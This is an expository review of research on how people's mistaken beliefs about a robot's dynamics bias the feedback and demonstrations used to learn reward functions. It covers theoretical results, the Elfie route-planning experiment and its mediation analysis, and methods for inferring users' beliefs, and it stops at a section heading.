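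People may also look ahead when a clip stops before the goal. Suppose both clips stop after two steps, when the robot on the shortcut has crossed one edge tile and has another to cross before the goal. Each clip contains two steps at −1, so both have a partial return of −2. But a viewer who holds the false belief and looks ahead will value the rest of the shortcut at 2/3 × 8 − 1/3 × 100 = −28 and the rest of the detour at 4. The true values are 8 for the shortcut and 4 for the detour.

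A designer could therefore reduce the influence of false beliefs by showing people finished runs and asking them to judge only the results. But the designer can't be sure that people will follow this instruction, and someone has to carry out the runs, including those that end in a fall. Single results are also noisy. On the slippery ground of Case B, the shortcut ends well four times in nine, and a person who scores only results will rate those runs highly.

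It also works only if people can see what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and gave positive feedback. That was an error about the present situation, not about dynamics. But when a robot goes behind a shelf or a video skips ahead, viewers have to fill in the missing part, and they will use T^H to do it.

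In Lang and Forré's model, a person's rating of a clip is a sum over features, such as "the parcel arrived" or "the robot was damaged". Each feature contributes how much the person likes it, multiplied by how strongly they believe it is present. Suppose a person values a delivery at 10 and damage at −100. They rate a clip at 10 if they believe that the parcel arrived and the robot is unharmed, and at about −23 if they believe that the parcel arrived but there is a one-in-three chance of damage. The learner can solve for both values from these two ratings and the beliefs behind them, but it couldn't if every clip left the person with the same mixture of beliefs. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the values can be determined when the person's beliefs across all the clips are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur, but the learner needs data on what the person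 believed about each clip.

### Why more behaviour doesn't settle the matter

A program can't separate a person's beliefs from their wants by observing behaviour alone, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, even for a program that has complete knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every situation. They call whatever turns a person's wants into actions a *planner*, which includes biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

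The detour in Case A, for example, fits a false belief about the ground and a dislike of edges equally well. It also fits someone who wants the robot to fall off but always picks the option that serves their aims worst. Watching people in more environments resolves some other ambiguities about rewards, but not necessarily this one.

Scientists often deal with such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that preferring the simplest one doesn't help here. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, the same pair with both signs reversed also fits it and is about as simple. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that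 the true explanation is more complicated than these, though they don't prove this.

Without any assumption about the planner, whatever the robot does, the person might have a reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which it can't get from observation. The matched-dynamics assumption is one, and it leads the learner to infer that the person in Case A dislikes edges. A weaker one is that the person is noisily rational under some unknown T^H. This rules out a person who always defeats their own aims, but leaves both the false belief and the dislike of edges as possible explanations. Telling the person that the ground is firm could distinguish them, as with Gong's waterproof robot, but the designer then has to assume that the person accepts the correction. Algorithms that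 estimate T^H, such as the one by Reddy and colleagues, also need assumptions of this kind.

The theorem doesn't show that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they are mistaken, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions. A designer must still choose an assumption, and leaving T^H out of the program amounts to choosing one.

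### How large the error can get

A designer who accepts that people are noisily rational may still have a slightly wrong idea of what they believe about the robot. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that, under the standard models, a learner that is at all wrong about the dynamics a person assumes can't guarantee a reward function with exactly the same best policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct dynamics would lead to a similar ranking of policies, but left that case for later work.

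Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the learner is wrong about the dynamics a person believes in, however small the error, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they call very large. An error in β, the learner's estimate of how careless the person is, doesn't harm the inferred ranking, so the learner can still recover what the person wants.

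The proof relies on changes in reward that cancel out under one set of odds but not under another. Suppose that a person thinks a route carries a 1 per cent chance of a fall, when the true chance is 1.1 per cent. Now suppose that their reward for arriving rises by 1,000 points and their reward for falling drops by 99,000. By their own odds the two changes cancel, since 0.99 × 1,000 equals 0.01 × 99,000, so they behave as before. By the true odds, the changes make the route worth 100 points less on average. Because the person's behaviour is the same with and without the changes, whatever rewards the learner infers from it will be far off in at least one of the two cases. The error can be arbitrarily large, because both changes can be scaled up together without affecting the person's behaviour.

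This result describes the worst case, and few people have rewards like these. Skalse and Abate suggest that a designer might avoid the problem by ruling out such reward functions in advance, if the true one is sure to remain. More data would not help, because the result holds even when the learner knows the person's behaviour perfectly. An earlier analysis by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also showed that small errors in the model of the person can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that further assumptions can keep the second error in proportion to the first. Skalse and Abate object to those assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Another is a technical condition called strong log-concavity, and Hong and colleagues don't say whether it usually holds.

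A more optimistic result comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from an expert driving a different car. They compare the policy it learns with the one it would have learned from an expert in a car like its own, and prove that the loss in performance is at most

γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² · d.

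Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of each later step, Rmax is the largest reward or penalty for any one step, and d measures how far the two sets of dynamics differ. The limit on the loss therefore shrinks in proportion to d, but the factor multiplying d can be enormous. If the chance of slipping differs by one percentage point, d is 0.02. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8 times Rmax, and the gap between the best and worst possible scores is 20 times Rmax. The limit is almost uninformative with γ at 0.99, which suits longer tasks, because it is then 198 times Rmax out of a possible 200.

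The two results are compatible because Viano and colleagues measure how well the robot performs in the environment where it learns, while Skalse and Abate ask whether it has learned what the person wants. The robot in Case A loses only 4 points on its original map, but it could lose far more on a map with longer detours. Skalse and Abate show that even with a perfect model of the person, a learner may infer a reward function that leads to the wrong behaviour under new dynamics. This matters for any vehicle whose maker changes its braking software after training.

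The bound also applies only indirectly to false beliefs. Viano and colleagues' expert is right about the car they are driving, and the difference is between two real cars. A person with a false belief acts in the same world as the robot, but their actions have results they didn't expect. The theorem fits better if the person draws or describes the path they expect the robot to take, because that path follows T^H.

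A program that learns what people want can also have an inaccurate model of the dynamics. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a program that infers a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of its runs. The program can't observe its situation directly, so it estimates it with a dynamics model learned from data. In their bound on the error in the inferred reward, more comparisons shrink one part but not the part due to the inaccurate dynamics model. They assume that people's comparisons reflect the true situation, so a false T^H would be a further source of error.

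Their guarantee also requires the influence of the system's past to fade quickly. If its sensors distinguish situations almost perfectly, then for any action, the probability distributions over what comes next must overlap by more than three-quarters for every pair of starting situations. Few vehicles meet that condition, because a car's position a second from now depends heavily on its current position. Dandekar and colleagues bound the error from a related mismatch, between a system's skill and people's beliefs about it.

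### When a false belief makes choices more informative

In all these results a false belief is a source of error, but it can also help a learner that knows about it. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and tested how well a program could infer their reward functions, first with a correct model of the bias and then assuming the people were noisily rational. They used simulations because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function to check the inference against.

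Two of the biases were false beliefs about dynamics. Simulated optimists multiplied the true probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the outcome's value), with a positive ω, so good outcomes seemed more likely than they were. Other simulated people raised each true probability to the power n and rescaled the results to add up to 1. A high n made them overestimate their control, and a low n made all the possible outcomes seem about equally likely. With n at 0.1, two outcomes with true probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent seemed to have probabilities of about 53 and 47 per cent.

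In 20 small random decision problems, the program inferred rewards best from optimists with ω = 3.16 and second best from people with n = 0.1. Both groups were more informative than perfectly rational people, provided the program modelled their bias correctly.

A task on a grid of slippery ice shows why. A rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their route doesn't reveal which they prefer, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one. Case A is similar. On firm ground, a person with accurate beliefs takes the shortcut however bad a fall would be. A person who believes the ground is slippery takes the detour only if a fall would be worse than losing 1.2 points. A learner that accounted for this false belief would therefore gain information about how bad a fall is that the better-informed person's choice couldn't provide.

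The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' program wrongly treated biased people as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. But a program that modelled the right kind of bias and got only its strength wrong still often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. That is encouraging for designers, who are more likely to know that users overestimate a car's grip than by how much.

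Each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once. Chan and colleagues also ran a driving simulation, but the bias was short-sighted planning, so we can learn little from it about false beliefs.

### Reward functions that people write by hand

A false belief can also affect a reward function that a designer writes directly instead of inferring from behaviour. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a designer who has certain results in mind, such as reaching one place and avoiding another, and uses their own internal model to choose rewards they expect to produce those results. If that model is wrong, the robot may behave differently from what the designer expected.

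In the cliff example, a designer who thinks the ground is firm might write +10 for the goal and −1 for each step, and leave out a penalty for falling because it seems impossible. On slippery ground, the shortcut is then worth 4/9 × 6, or about 2.7, and the detour is worth 2, so the robot takes the shortcut and falls five times in nine. The error is the same as in Case B, except that the designer has written it into the reward function instead of the program inferring it. In a similar example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, a person might not forbid a robot from jumping onto a table, because they don't think it can.

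They also prove that sometimes no reward function both looks right to the supervisor and makes the robot do what the supervisor wants. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor therefore makes the robot press the unsafe switch.

The example seems to depend on how the supervisor can express the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to an action in a situation, and the robot can't act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward being in the safe state, a robot with an accurate model of the dynamics would press the correct switch despite the supervisor's mistake. Viano and colleagues attach rewards to situations because the right action depends on the dynamics. The practical advice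 is to reward results instead of methods, though that wouldn't have helped the designer who left out falls.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's remedy is a program that works out which situations the person would have expected the robot to visit or avoid, given the rewards they wrote and their internal model. It then searches for a policy that meets all these expectations under the true dynamics. If it can't find one, it queries the person with questions such as "Do I need to avoid this place?" In simulated grid worlds of up to 144 squares, it needed between about 1 and 14 questions on average. For comparison, they adapted a method that treats the written rewards as evidence of a single true reward function. That method uses no queries, and in most settings its policies violated at least one expectation on average.

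No people took part, and the simulated users always answered correctly. A real supervisor who thinks a place is harmless may say that the robot needn't avoid it, and so repeat the original mistake. The program also needs the person's internal model from the start, and Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that another method supplies it.

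## Experiments that change people's beliefs and record their feedback

The errors that theorists describe arise only if people's feedback follows their internal models of how the robot moves. Someone judging a robot's route could instead go by habit, by how neat the route looks, or by what they think the researcher hopes to see. Researchers can test this by changing what people believe about the dynamics, keeping their goal the same, and checking whether their feedback changes. Shaheen and colleagues did this with 211 people and published the result in August 2026 at IJCAI-ECAI, an artificial intelligence conference. Dandekar and colleagues had already run a related experiment on beliefs about a self-driving car's skill.

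### Planning a route for Elfie

Shaheen and colleagues built an online game in which participants help Elfie the Elf reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Each of the 20 maps is a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with 12 to 25 holes. The researchers worked out the best policy for firm ground and the best policy for slippery ground on each map. On slippery ground, tiles next to a hole have the same one-in-three chance of a slip as in the cliff example. The points were also the same as in that example, except that later rewards counted for less. The researchers picked maps on which the two policies agree for three steps and then differ widely, so that they could tell from a participant's route which kind of ground the participant had in mind.

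All participants first saw pictures of dry yellow grass and of ice and snow. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of these two terrains and took baseline measurements. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the cliff edge and on one well away from it, and drew routes of their own.

Participants then read a message announcing new information. Half read "Relax: Stable Ground!" and learned that Elfie would not slip at an edge. The other half read "BE CAREFUL!" and learned that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Both versions added that tiles away from the cliffs were always safe. The messages were assigned at random, so some people looking at ice read that it was firm, and some looking at grass read that it was slippery. The two pictures and two messages made four groups of about 53 people each.

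Elfie never carried out the plans. People revise their internal models as they watch a machine move, so seeing Elfie cross safely or fall would have changed the belief that the message had given participants. Participants knew that they were only planning, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed three times to answer two questions about this.

If Elfie never moves, the game has no true dynamics, so neither message is true or false. The experiment therefore shows how beliefs about dynamics affect feedback, and applying this to *false* beliefs is an inference. The inference is safe because people can't tell their own false beliefs from their true ones, so they can't act on them differently.

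### Three games and two scores

After the message, participants again rated the risk of slipping, then played three games in random order, each with a practice map and five scored maps. In the comparison game, they chose between two routes, one based on each policy, with some random variation. In the correction game, they dragged points on an existing route to change it. Three of the five starting routes conflicted with the picture of the ground, so anyone who accepted every route unchanged would have stood out.

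The third game was based on the idea of an off switch. Participants could place up to five obstacles on Elfie's planned route, and each time she kept the route up to the obstacle and replanned from there. Shaheen and colleagues call these off-switch interventions, but they are closer to a series of corrections. Nobody had to decide in half a second whether to stop a moving machine, so the game provides little evidence about how drivers brake.

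The measure of belief was a single answer on a scale from 1 to 5, to the question of how likely Elfie was to slip on the route beside the edge. The measure of feedback was more elaborate. The researchers used dynamic time warping, a method that pairs up the points of two paths even when one is longer than the other and adds up the gaps. This gave the distance from each participant's route to the firm-ground route, d_stable, and to the slippery-ground route, d_slippery. They combined the two as

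Y = (d_stable + (125 − d_slippery)) / 2,

where 125 is the distance between a straight line across the map and a path round its perimeter.

Suppose the two reference routes on a map are 100 apart. A participant who reproduces the firm-ground route scores (0 + 25) / 2, or 12.5, and one who reproduces the slippery-ground route scores (100 + 125) / 2, or 112.5. High scores therefore mean cautious feedback. Middle scores are harder to interpret, because a route halfway between the two scores 62.5, and so does one that is 100 away from both. This probably adds noise to the results without biasing them.

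### How mediation analysis splits an effect

If a message changes people's feedback, *mediation analysis* is the usual way to test whether it does so by changing what they believe. For example, *Biofortification, Crop Adoption and Health Information* examined a randomly assigned programme in Mozambique and Uganda to estimate how much of its effect on farmers' adoption of a crop came through better knowledge of nutrition. Knowledge is the *mediator* here, the variable through which the programme may affect adoption.

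Write Y(t, m) for what a person does when they have received treatment t (1 for the programme, 0 for none) and their mediator has the value m. Write M(1) and M(0) for the values that the mediator would take with and without the programme. Then

indirect effect = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)),

direct effect = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t)).

The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when only the mediator changes, and the direct effect is how much it changes when only the treatment does. On average, the two add up to the total effect. In the Elfie game, the indirect effect compares a person who reads "Relax" and believes it with the same person reading "Relax" but holding the belief that "BE CAREFUL!" would have given them. Researchers can't observe the second case, so they have to estimate the comparison from groups.

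Shaheen and colleagues measured how far the message moved the belief rating (a) and how closely feedback followed the rating among people who had read the same message (b). The indirect effect is the product, ab. The direct effect, c′, is the message's remaining effect on feedback after accounting for the rating. They did this separately for grass and ice, and adjusted for the baseline ratings and routes.

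### What the messages changed

| | Picture of grass | Picture of ice |
|---|---|---|
| Message to belief (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Belief to feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, through belief (ab) | −0.593 (95% CI −0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (95% CI −0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect (c′) | −0.475 | −0.662 |
| Sum of indirect and direct | −1.068 | −0.989 |

Both scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how far scores typically are from the average. The minus signs mean that the "Relax" message made people think the edge was less dangerous and moved their feedback away from the cautious routes. On grass, people who read it rated the edge 1.326 standard deviations less dangerous than people who read the warning. The b figures are positive because people who thought the edge was more dangerous gave more cautious feedback.

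Shaheen and colleagues don't state how they coded the two messages. The usual choices are 0 and 1, which makes each figure the full gap between the groups, or −1 and +1, which makes it half the gap. With the second coding, the groups would be 2.65 standard deviations apart on grass and 1.84 on ice, which is more spread than a standardised score can have, so the figures must be full gaps.

The researchers calculated the confidence intervals by drawing 20,000 pairs of values for a and b from the ranges that the data allowed and multiplying each pair. Neither interval includes zero, so under the method's assumptions, an indirect effect of the estimated sign is well supported in both cases.

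The bottom row of the table is simple addition, and it may be the most useful part. A warning of a few lines had a large effect, moving feedback by about one standard deviation whichever picture people saw. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had read the warning would give more cautious feedback than a randomly chosen person who had not roughly four times in five.

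The message changed beliefs less on ice than on grass. Perhaps seeing a picture of ice made people less willing to believe that it was firm. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it could also be due to chance. Participants on ice also became slightly less cautious, by 0.168 standard deviations between their first and third games. The warning's effect may have faded, or people may have got bored.

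### Whether belief does the work

Participants were randomly assigned to messages but not to beliefs, and this is the weak point of the analysis. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* sets out four conditions about confounding that such an analysis usually needs. The first two are that no unobserved factor influences both the treatment and the mediator, or both the treatment and the outcome. Random assignment satisfies these, but it doesn't guarantee the other two, which are that no unobserved factor influences both the mediator and the outcome, and that no factor changed by the treatment influences both.

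The link from belief to feedback depends on those two conditions. *Causal mediation and sensitivity analysis for mixed-scale data* calls the assumption about the mediator generally the more problematic one. In an example about job seekers' confidence, it calls this assumption unfalsifiable because it amounts to claiming that the researchers have measured every common cause.

Caution is one possible common cause. Timid people may rate every edge as risky and also prefer roundabout routes, whatever they believe about the ground. The analysis helps address this by adjusting for the baseline routes people drew before they received the message, which would already reflect their timidity.

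Baseline measures help much less with participants who are simply keen to cooperate. Such a person would give a high danger rating and cautious feedback after reading the warning, but a low rating and bold feedback after reading "Relax". Less cooperative people would shift both their ratings and their feedback less. Ratings and feedback would therefore be correlated within each group even if nobody had formed a belief about the ground. The baseline measures can't detect this because they are taken before participants have a message to cooperate with.

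Psychologists call this general problem a *demand effect*, meaning that participants do what they think the experimenter wants. Shaheen and colleagues reply that they described how the ground behaves in their messages and never told people which route to choose. That is partly fair, but "BE CAREFUL!" is close to an order. The messages also contain the answer to the rating question. Someone who has just read that cliff edges are "completely safe" can tell which number to click without imagining the ground. Participants also received course credit or $5 each for planning journeys that never took place, so a bad plan had no consequences for them.

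On both grass and ice, people who had judged the edge more dangerous from the picture alone still tended to do so after reading the message. This is some evidence against pure obedience, because participants who were only obeying would have repeated the message and ignored the picture. At least some people seem to have weighed the message against what they had seen, as people do when they form a belief.

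A *sensitivity analysis* can estimate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to eliminate the indirect effect. *Normative vs personal attitudes toward persons with HIV*, a study from rural Uganda, includes one because its researchers thought the assumption about their mediator probably did not hold. They add that even assigning the mediator at random would not have established it. Shaheen and colleagues report no such analysis. A rough calculation from their published figures, treating each picture as a sample of about 100 people, suggests that a hidden factor would have to account for about 38 per cent of the remaining variation in both ratings and feedback to eliminate the effect. Given the adjustment for baseline routes, a personality trait seems unlikely to account for that much. Attention to the message, or willingness to go along with it, is a more plausible explanation.

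The direct effects can also be interpreted in several ways. Combined with the indirect effects, they imply that belief accounted for 56 per cent of the effect on grass and 33 per cent on ice, but these shares deserve little trust. A single rating on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what someone believes about slippery ground. If the rating misses part of the belief, the analysis will attribute that part's influence to the direct effect and understate the role of belief. The direct effect may instead reflect the alarming tone of the warning, or obedience. Shaheen and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that planning around danger may simply take more effort.

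People with the same stated goal gave different feedback when the ground was described to them differently. The total effect was about one standard deviation, and because the descriptions were randomly assigned, attributing the effect to them requires no assumption about mediators. It is less certain how much of the effect came through belief in the strict sense, although belief remains the most natural explanation.

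### Whether all feedback is affected equally

Shaheen and colleagues report that the effect held across comparisons, corrections and interventions, and was the same for both pictures. If so, a designer couldn't avoid the problem by switching from one form of feedback to another.

Their evidence is that the tests for differences were not significant. For the three games, the p-values were at least 0.428 on grass and 0.120 on ice. But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. In the comparison between pictures, the indirect effect was 0.267 larger on grass than on ice, with a confidence interval from 0.102 smaller to 0.641 larger. The data are therefore compatible with a difference bigger than the average indirect effect, which was 0.460. To claim equality, the researchers would have needed to set in advance a margin for differences too small to matter, then show that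 the whole interval fell within it.

The three games also closely resemble each other. They all show a whole route from above on the same kind of map, and the researchers scored them with the same formula. The effect might differ for other kinds of feedback, such as star ratings, spoken complaints or a hand on a robot's arm. But the experiment does show that the effect isn't confined to one of the three games, so designers can't assume that corrections are immune to it.

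The participants are another reason not to rely on the exact figures. About 97 per cent were affiliated with Arizona State University, where the researchers work, and their average age was 20. Most had little familiarity with AI. Other people probably act on their beliefs too, but those who know a particular robot well might dismiss a message that contradicts their experience, and people who label robot behaviour for a living might follow instructions more closely than students do.

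No replication or published critique seems to have appeared by early October 2026, only two months after the conference. Shaheen and colleagues have published the games, code and anonymised data, so other researchers can run the missing sensitivity analysis without recruiting new participants.

### Nobody trained a system on the answers

Shaheen and colleagues collected the feedback but didn't infer a reward function from it or train Elfie on the result, so they did not measure any harm. Measuring it would require giving a standard learning program the warned group's feedback, telling the program that the ground is firm, and scoring the trained agent by the original points. The theory predicts that this agent would take needless detours, and that an agent taught by people who believed "Relax" would fall when it walked on ice.

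It is hard to guess from the size of a shift in feedback how bad a reward function or policy learned from it would be. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that went beyond collecting feedback, learning reward functions from it and testing the resulting policies. The researchers wanted people's comparisons to fit the formula that a learning program uses. In one experiment, they reworded the question people were asked about a task where actions can have random results.

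A question aimed at how much each clip changes the agent's prospects produced learned rewards that led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the ordinary question did. A question aimed at regret (the shortfall from the best decisions) gave better results than the ordinary question when the program had many comparisons to learn from, but no better, and sometimes worse, results when it had few. So even a deliberate change in how people answer can improve the learned reward, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the formula and the amount of data. A change of one standard deviation in Elfie's routes could likewise be serious or trivial.

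### Beliefs about what a car can do

Dandekar and colleagues changed people's beliefs about how well the car will drive once training is over, rather than about what happens to it at the edge of a road. When viewers predict what the car will do after a clip ends, their prediction depends on how capable they think it is. The standard regret model assumes the car will drive as well as possible. Dandekar and colleagues propose a model of preferences that explicitly includes people's beliefs about the agent's capabilities.

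They also ask what people *ought* to believe when they give feedback. Judging by the standard of a perfect driver can backfire, even if perfection is what the designer wants, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a cliff road saves ten minutes, and a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. For a perfect driver, the cliff road is worth 10 minutes. But if the best car that training can produce will leave the road one time in 50, the cliff road is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or about −10 minutes. Evaluators who picture a perfect driver will teach the car to take the cliff road, when passengers would be better off if evaluators had a realistic idea of the car and sent it the long way round.

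Dandekar and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the policy the program finally learns can't exceed a limit that depends on the mismatch between people's actual beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs. A small mismatch therefore guarantees a small error, but a large mismatch may still do no harm. In experiments with simulated evaluators, they found that assuming an optimal agent was often the worse choice, though the assumption does no harm where the best route is the same for a perfect driver and a mediocre one.

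In the human-subject study, different groups were primed with different impressions of a car's abilities, then watched videos of it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. People's beliefs about the car significantly affected which clips they preferred, and simple interventions shifted those beliefs. This agrees with the Elfie experiment, in a setting that looks much more like the road. In both experiments, though, the beliefs came from the researchers, and primed participants may only have been acting as if they held them.

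A designer would have to correct beliefs about a car's dynamics differently from beliefs about its final skill. The dynamics exist before anyone gives feedback, so an engineer can measure the car's braking distance, for example, and tell people the answer. The car's final skill depends partly on the feedback people are about to give, so a designer can only forecast it, and if the forecast is wrong, the corrected belief will be wrong too.

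The Elfie game isolates dynamics fairly well because participants judged complete routes, so Elfie's skill at choosing them hardly mattered in comparisons and corrections. The separation isn't perfect, though. Both messages mention Elfie "accidentally" slipping, which a participant could take as a remark about her clumsiness. In the intervention game, people also watched her replan, which may have influenced their view of her judgement.

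### The claim to be first

Shaheen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first empirical evidence that people's understanding of dynamics mediates their feedback in sequential decisions, where each step affects the next. They consider Dandekar and colleagues' experiment the closest earlier one, but note that it concerns capability and only one form of feedback. That distinction is real but less sharp than they suggest, because skill and dynamics overlap.

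Another line of research is more relevant to beliefs about dynamics but less relevant to feedback. Psychologists have long used a game called the two-stage task. A player picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to one place but occasionally to another, where the player makes a second choice that may win a reward. Suppose a player picks option A, lands in the place that A seldom leads to, and wins. A player who understands the odds will switch to B, which leads to that place more often, while one who merely repeats what paid off will stay with A. Most players seemed to mix the two strategies, and researchers concluded that the brain runs two learning systems side by side.

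Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, suspected that some players of the two-stage task were reasoning well from a wrong idea of the rules. They turned the instructions into stories that gave a reason for the rare transitions. 21 people played a version about magic carpets, and 24 played one about spaceships. A later article, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, reports that players who had read a story behaved much more like people who plan with the rules in mind. Feher da Silva and Hare also used simulations to show that a player who plans carefully with a false model can appear to be acting out of simple habit.

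Psychologists had evidence years earlier that a better explanation of a task's dynamics changes the decisions people make in it, and that an observer who makes unchecked assumptions about the player's model of the task will misread those decisions. Shaheen and colleagues studied decisions that give feedback, in three forms, on someone else's plan, and they also measured people's beliefs between the explanation and the feedback. Their claim to be first is plausible if it is limited to this combination.

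### Beliefs that people bring with them

In the Elfie game, the researchers supplied the belief in large letters a minute or two before measuring its effect. But people usually pick up false beliefs about real machines from films, older cars or a single bad experience, and often can't say where those beliefs came from. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that their manipulation was drastic and that real misconceptions may be subtler.

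An induced belief could have a larger effect than a natural one, because it is fresh and extreme and the participant has just answered a question about it. It could also have a smaller effect, because people are likely to be less invested in a belief they have just read on a screen than in one they have held for years. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also can't show whether beliefs are hidden in practice, since the belief was printed on the screen and everyone involved knew about it.

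Researchers have also come across false beliefs that they did not plant. Feher da Silva and Hare found evidence that many players of the two-stage task misunderstood it in important ways. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019), novices taught a robot by demonstration, and many chose poor examples until they received guidance. The researchers took this improvement as a sign that the novices had started with a wrong idea of how the robot learns, but it could also have other causes, such as practice.

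The Elfie experiment also does not show whether people would keep such beliefs after watching the machine move. Shaheen and colleagues concede that watching might correct the beliefs, but doubt that it is a complete remedy, because cautious people prevent the event that would reveal the error and others explain it away. They extend the argument to systems in which person and machine adapt to each other. They say repeated interaction can bring the person's and the machine's models closer, but someone who consistently avoids a harmless spot will still appear to dislike it.

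Some independent evidence supports their doubts. Castro Rodrigues and co-workers (2022) had people play a version of the two-stage task over several sessions without explaining how it worked. According to Neuroscience News' *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems?*, only a small minority of about 200 players worked out how to plan with the rules. But those players had to infer hidden odds from a long run of wins and losses. Seeing a robot slide off a bank is much easier to learn from, and the drivers who learned to change lanes in the dark needed only a few trials with clear results. Watching probably corrects beliefs about visible, frequent events far better than beliefs about small risks.

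Correcting people's beliefs about a robot may not improve the robot. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), a robot signalled to its teachers what it had and hadn't learned. This made the teachers' beliefs about the robot more accurate, even in conditions where the robot learned no better as a result. In one of those conditions, the robot lacked the information to learn the task at all, and the most useful thing a teacher could discover was that there was no point in continuing.

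All these teachers were wrong about the learner, not about the physical world, so the studies are related to the Elfie experiment but do not repeat it. One of them, *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), suggests a way to find beliefs that experimenters did not plant. Its program learns a card-sorting rule from a person who places cards for it. When the person's choice of card makes sense only if they are mistaken about what the program has already learned, the program reports what it has learned about the point they seem to be teaching. It infers the person's beliefs from the cards, without ever asking about them.

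## Studies that infer people's beliefs from what they do

Researchers have also tried to infer from people's behaviour how they believe a machine moves. When someone's actions look foolish, their methods all search for different rules of movement under which those actions would make sense.

The example of the robot at the cliff edge shows how such a search works. Suppose the program knows the person's reward function, under which a safe shortcut is worth 6 points, the detour 2 and a fall −100. If the person puts the chance of slipping on each edge tile at p, the shortcut is worth 106(1 − p)² − 100 points to them. This is less than 2 whenever p is above 1.9 per cent, so choosing the detour shows only that they put p above that figure. If they still choose the detour when it takes 30 steps and is worth −20 points, they must put p above 13 per cent. Choices on further maps can narrow the range,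 provided the person is fairly consistent.

Here the program fixes the reward function and solves for T^H, the reverse of what it does under the matched-dynamics assumption.

### Known goals, unknown beliefs

Reddy and colleagues call their method inverse soft Q-learning. It starts from recordings of someone attempting several tasks whose reward functions the program knows, such as steering to different targets. The program assumes that people make noisily rational choices based on a Q that obeys the *soft Bellman equation*:

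Q(s, a) = Σ T^H(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

This is the earlier formula for Q, except that γ discounts later rewards and V is a softened maximum. V is close to the value of the best action when that action is clearly better than the rest.

The program has to find a separate Q for each task and a single T^H that all the tasks share. It adjusts them to make this sum as small as possible:

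−Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) · Σ δ(s, a)².

The left-hand term is small when Q makes the recorded actions likely. The right-hand term penalises δ, the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, with a weight set by ρ. Without this penalty, the program could pick any Q that favours the recorded actions and would learn nothing about T^H. The penalty keeps Q close to what a person with the known rewards would work out from T^H.

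Even with known rewards, one task isn't enough to infer what a person believes. If every recording shows someone steering to the same target, any sequence of button presses is consistent with the person thinking that each press leads straight there. Adding other targets rules this out, because the same press can't lead straight to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person expects a result that some available action would really produce, but is wrong about which action produces it. This assumption fits someone who has mixed up two buttons, but not someone who thinks the robot can pass through walls.

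In a simulated seven-by-seven grid, the program's estimates of T^H improved with data from more tasks. Assuming that the simulated user had mixed up the buttons helped when the mix-up was the same on every square, but the effect of this assumption varied when the mix-up differed from square to square.

In another simulation, the user moved a point with arrow keys that controlled its acceleration, but believed that the keys controlled its speed and that inertia did not exist. Cloete and Wallis attribute much the same error to drivers who change lanes without seeing the road. The simulated user swung back and forth around the target or left the area, and the program correctly inferred the false belief from these failures. However, the program had 1,000 recorded attempts at each of 49 tasks, far more than most people would be willing to make.

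Once the program has an estimate of T^H, it can infer from the user's command where they expected the machine to go next, then send the command that will actually take it closest to there. This doesn't require knowing the user's goal.

### Twelve people land a spacecraft

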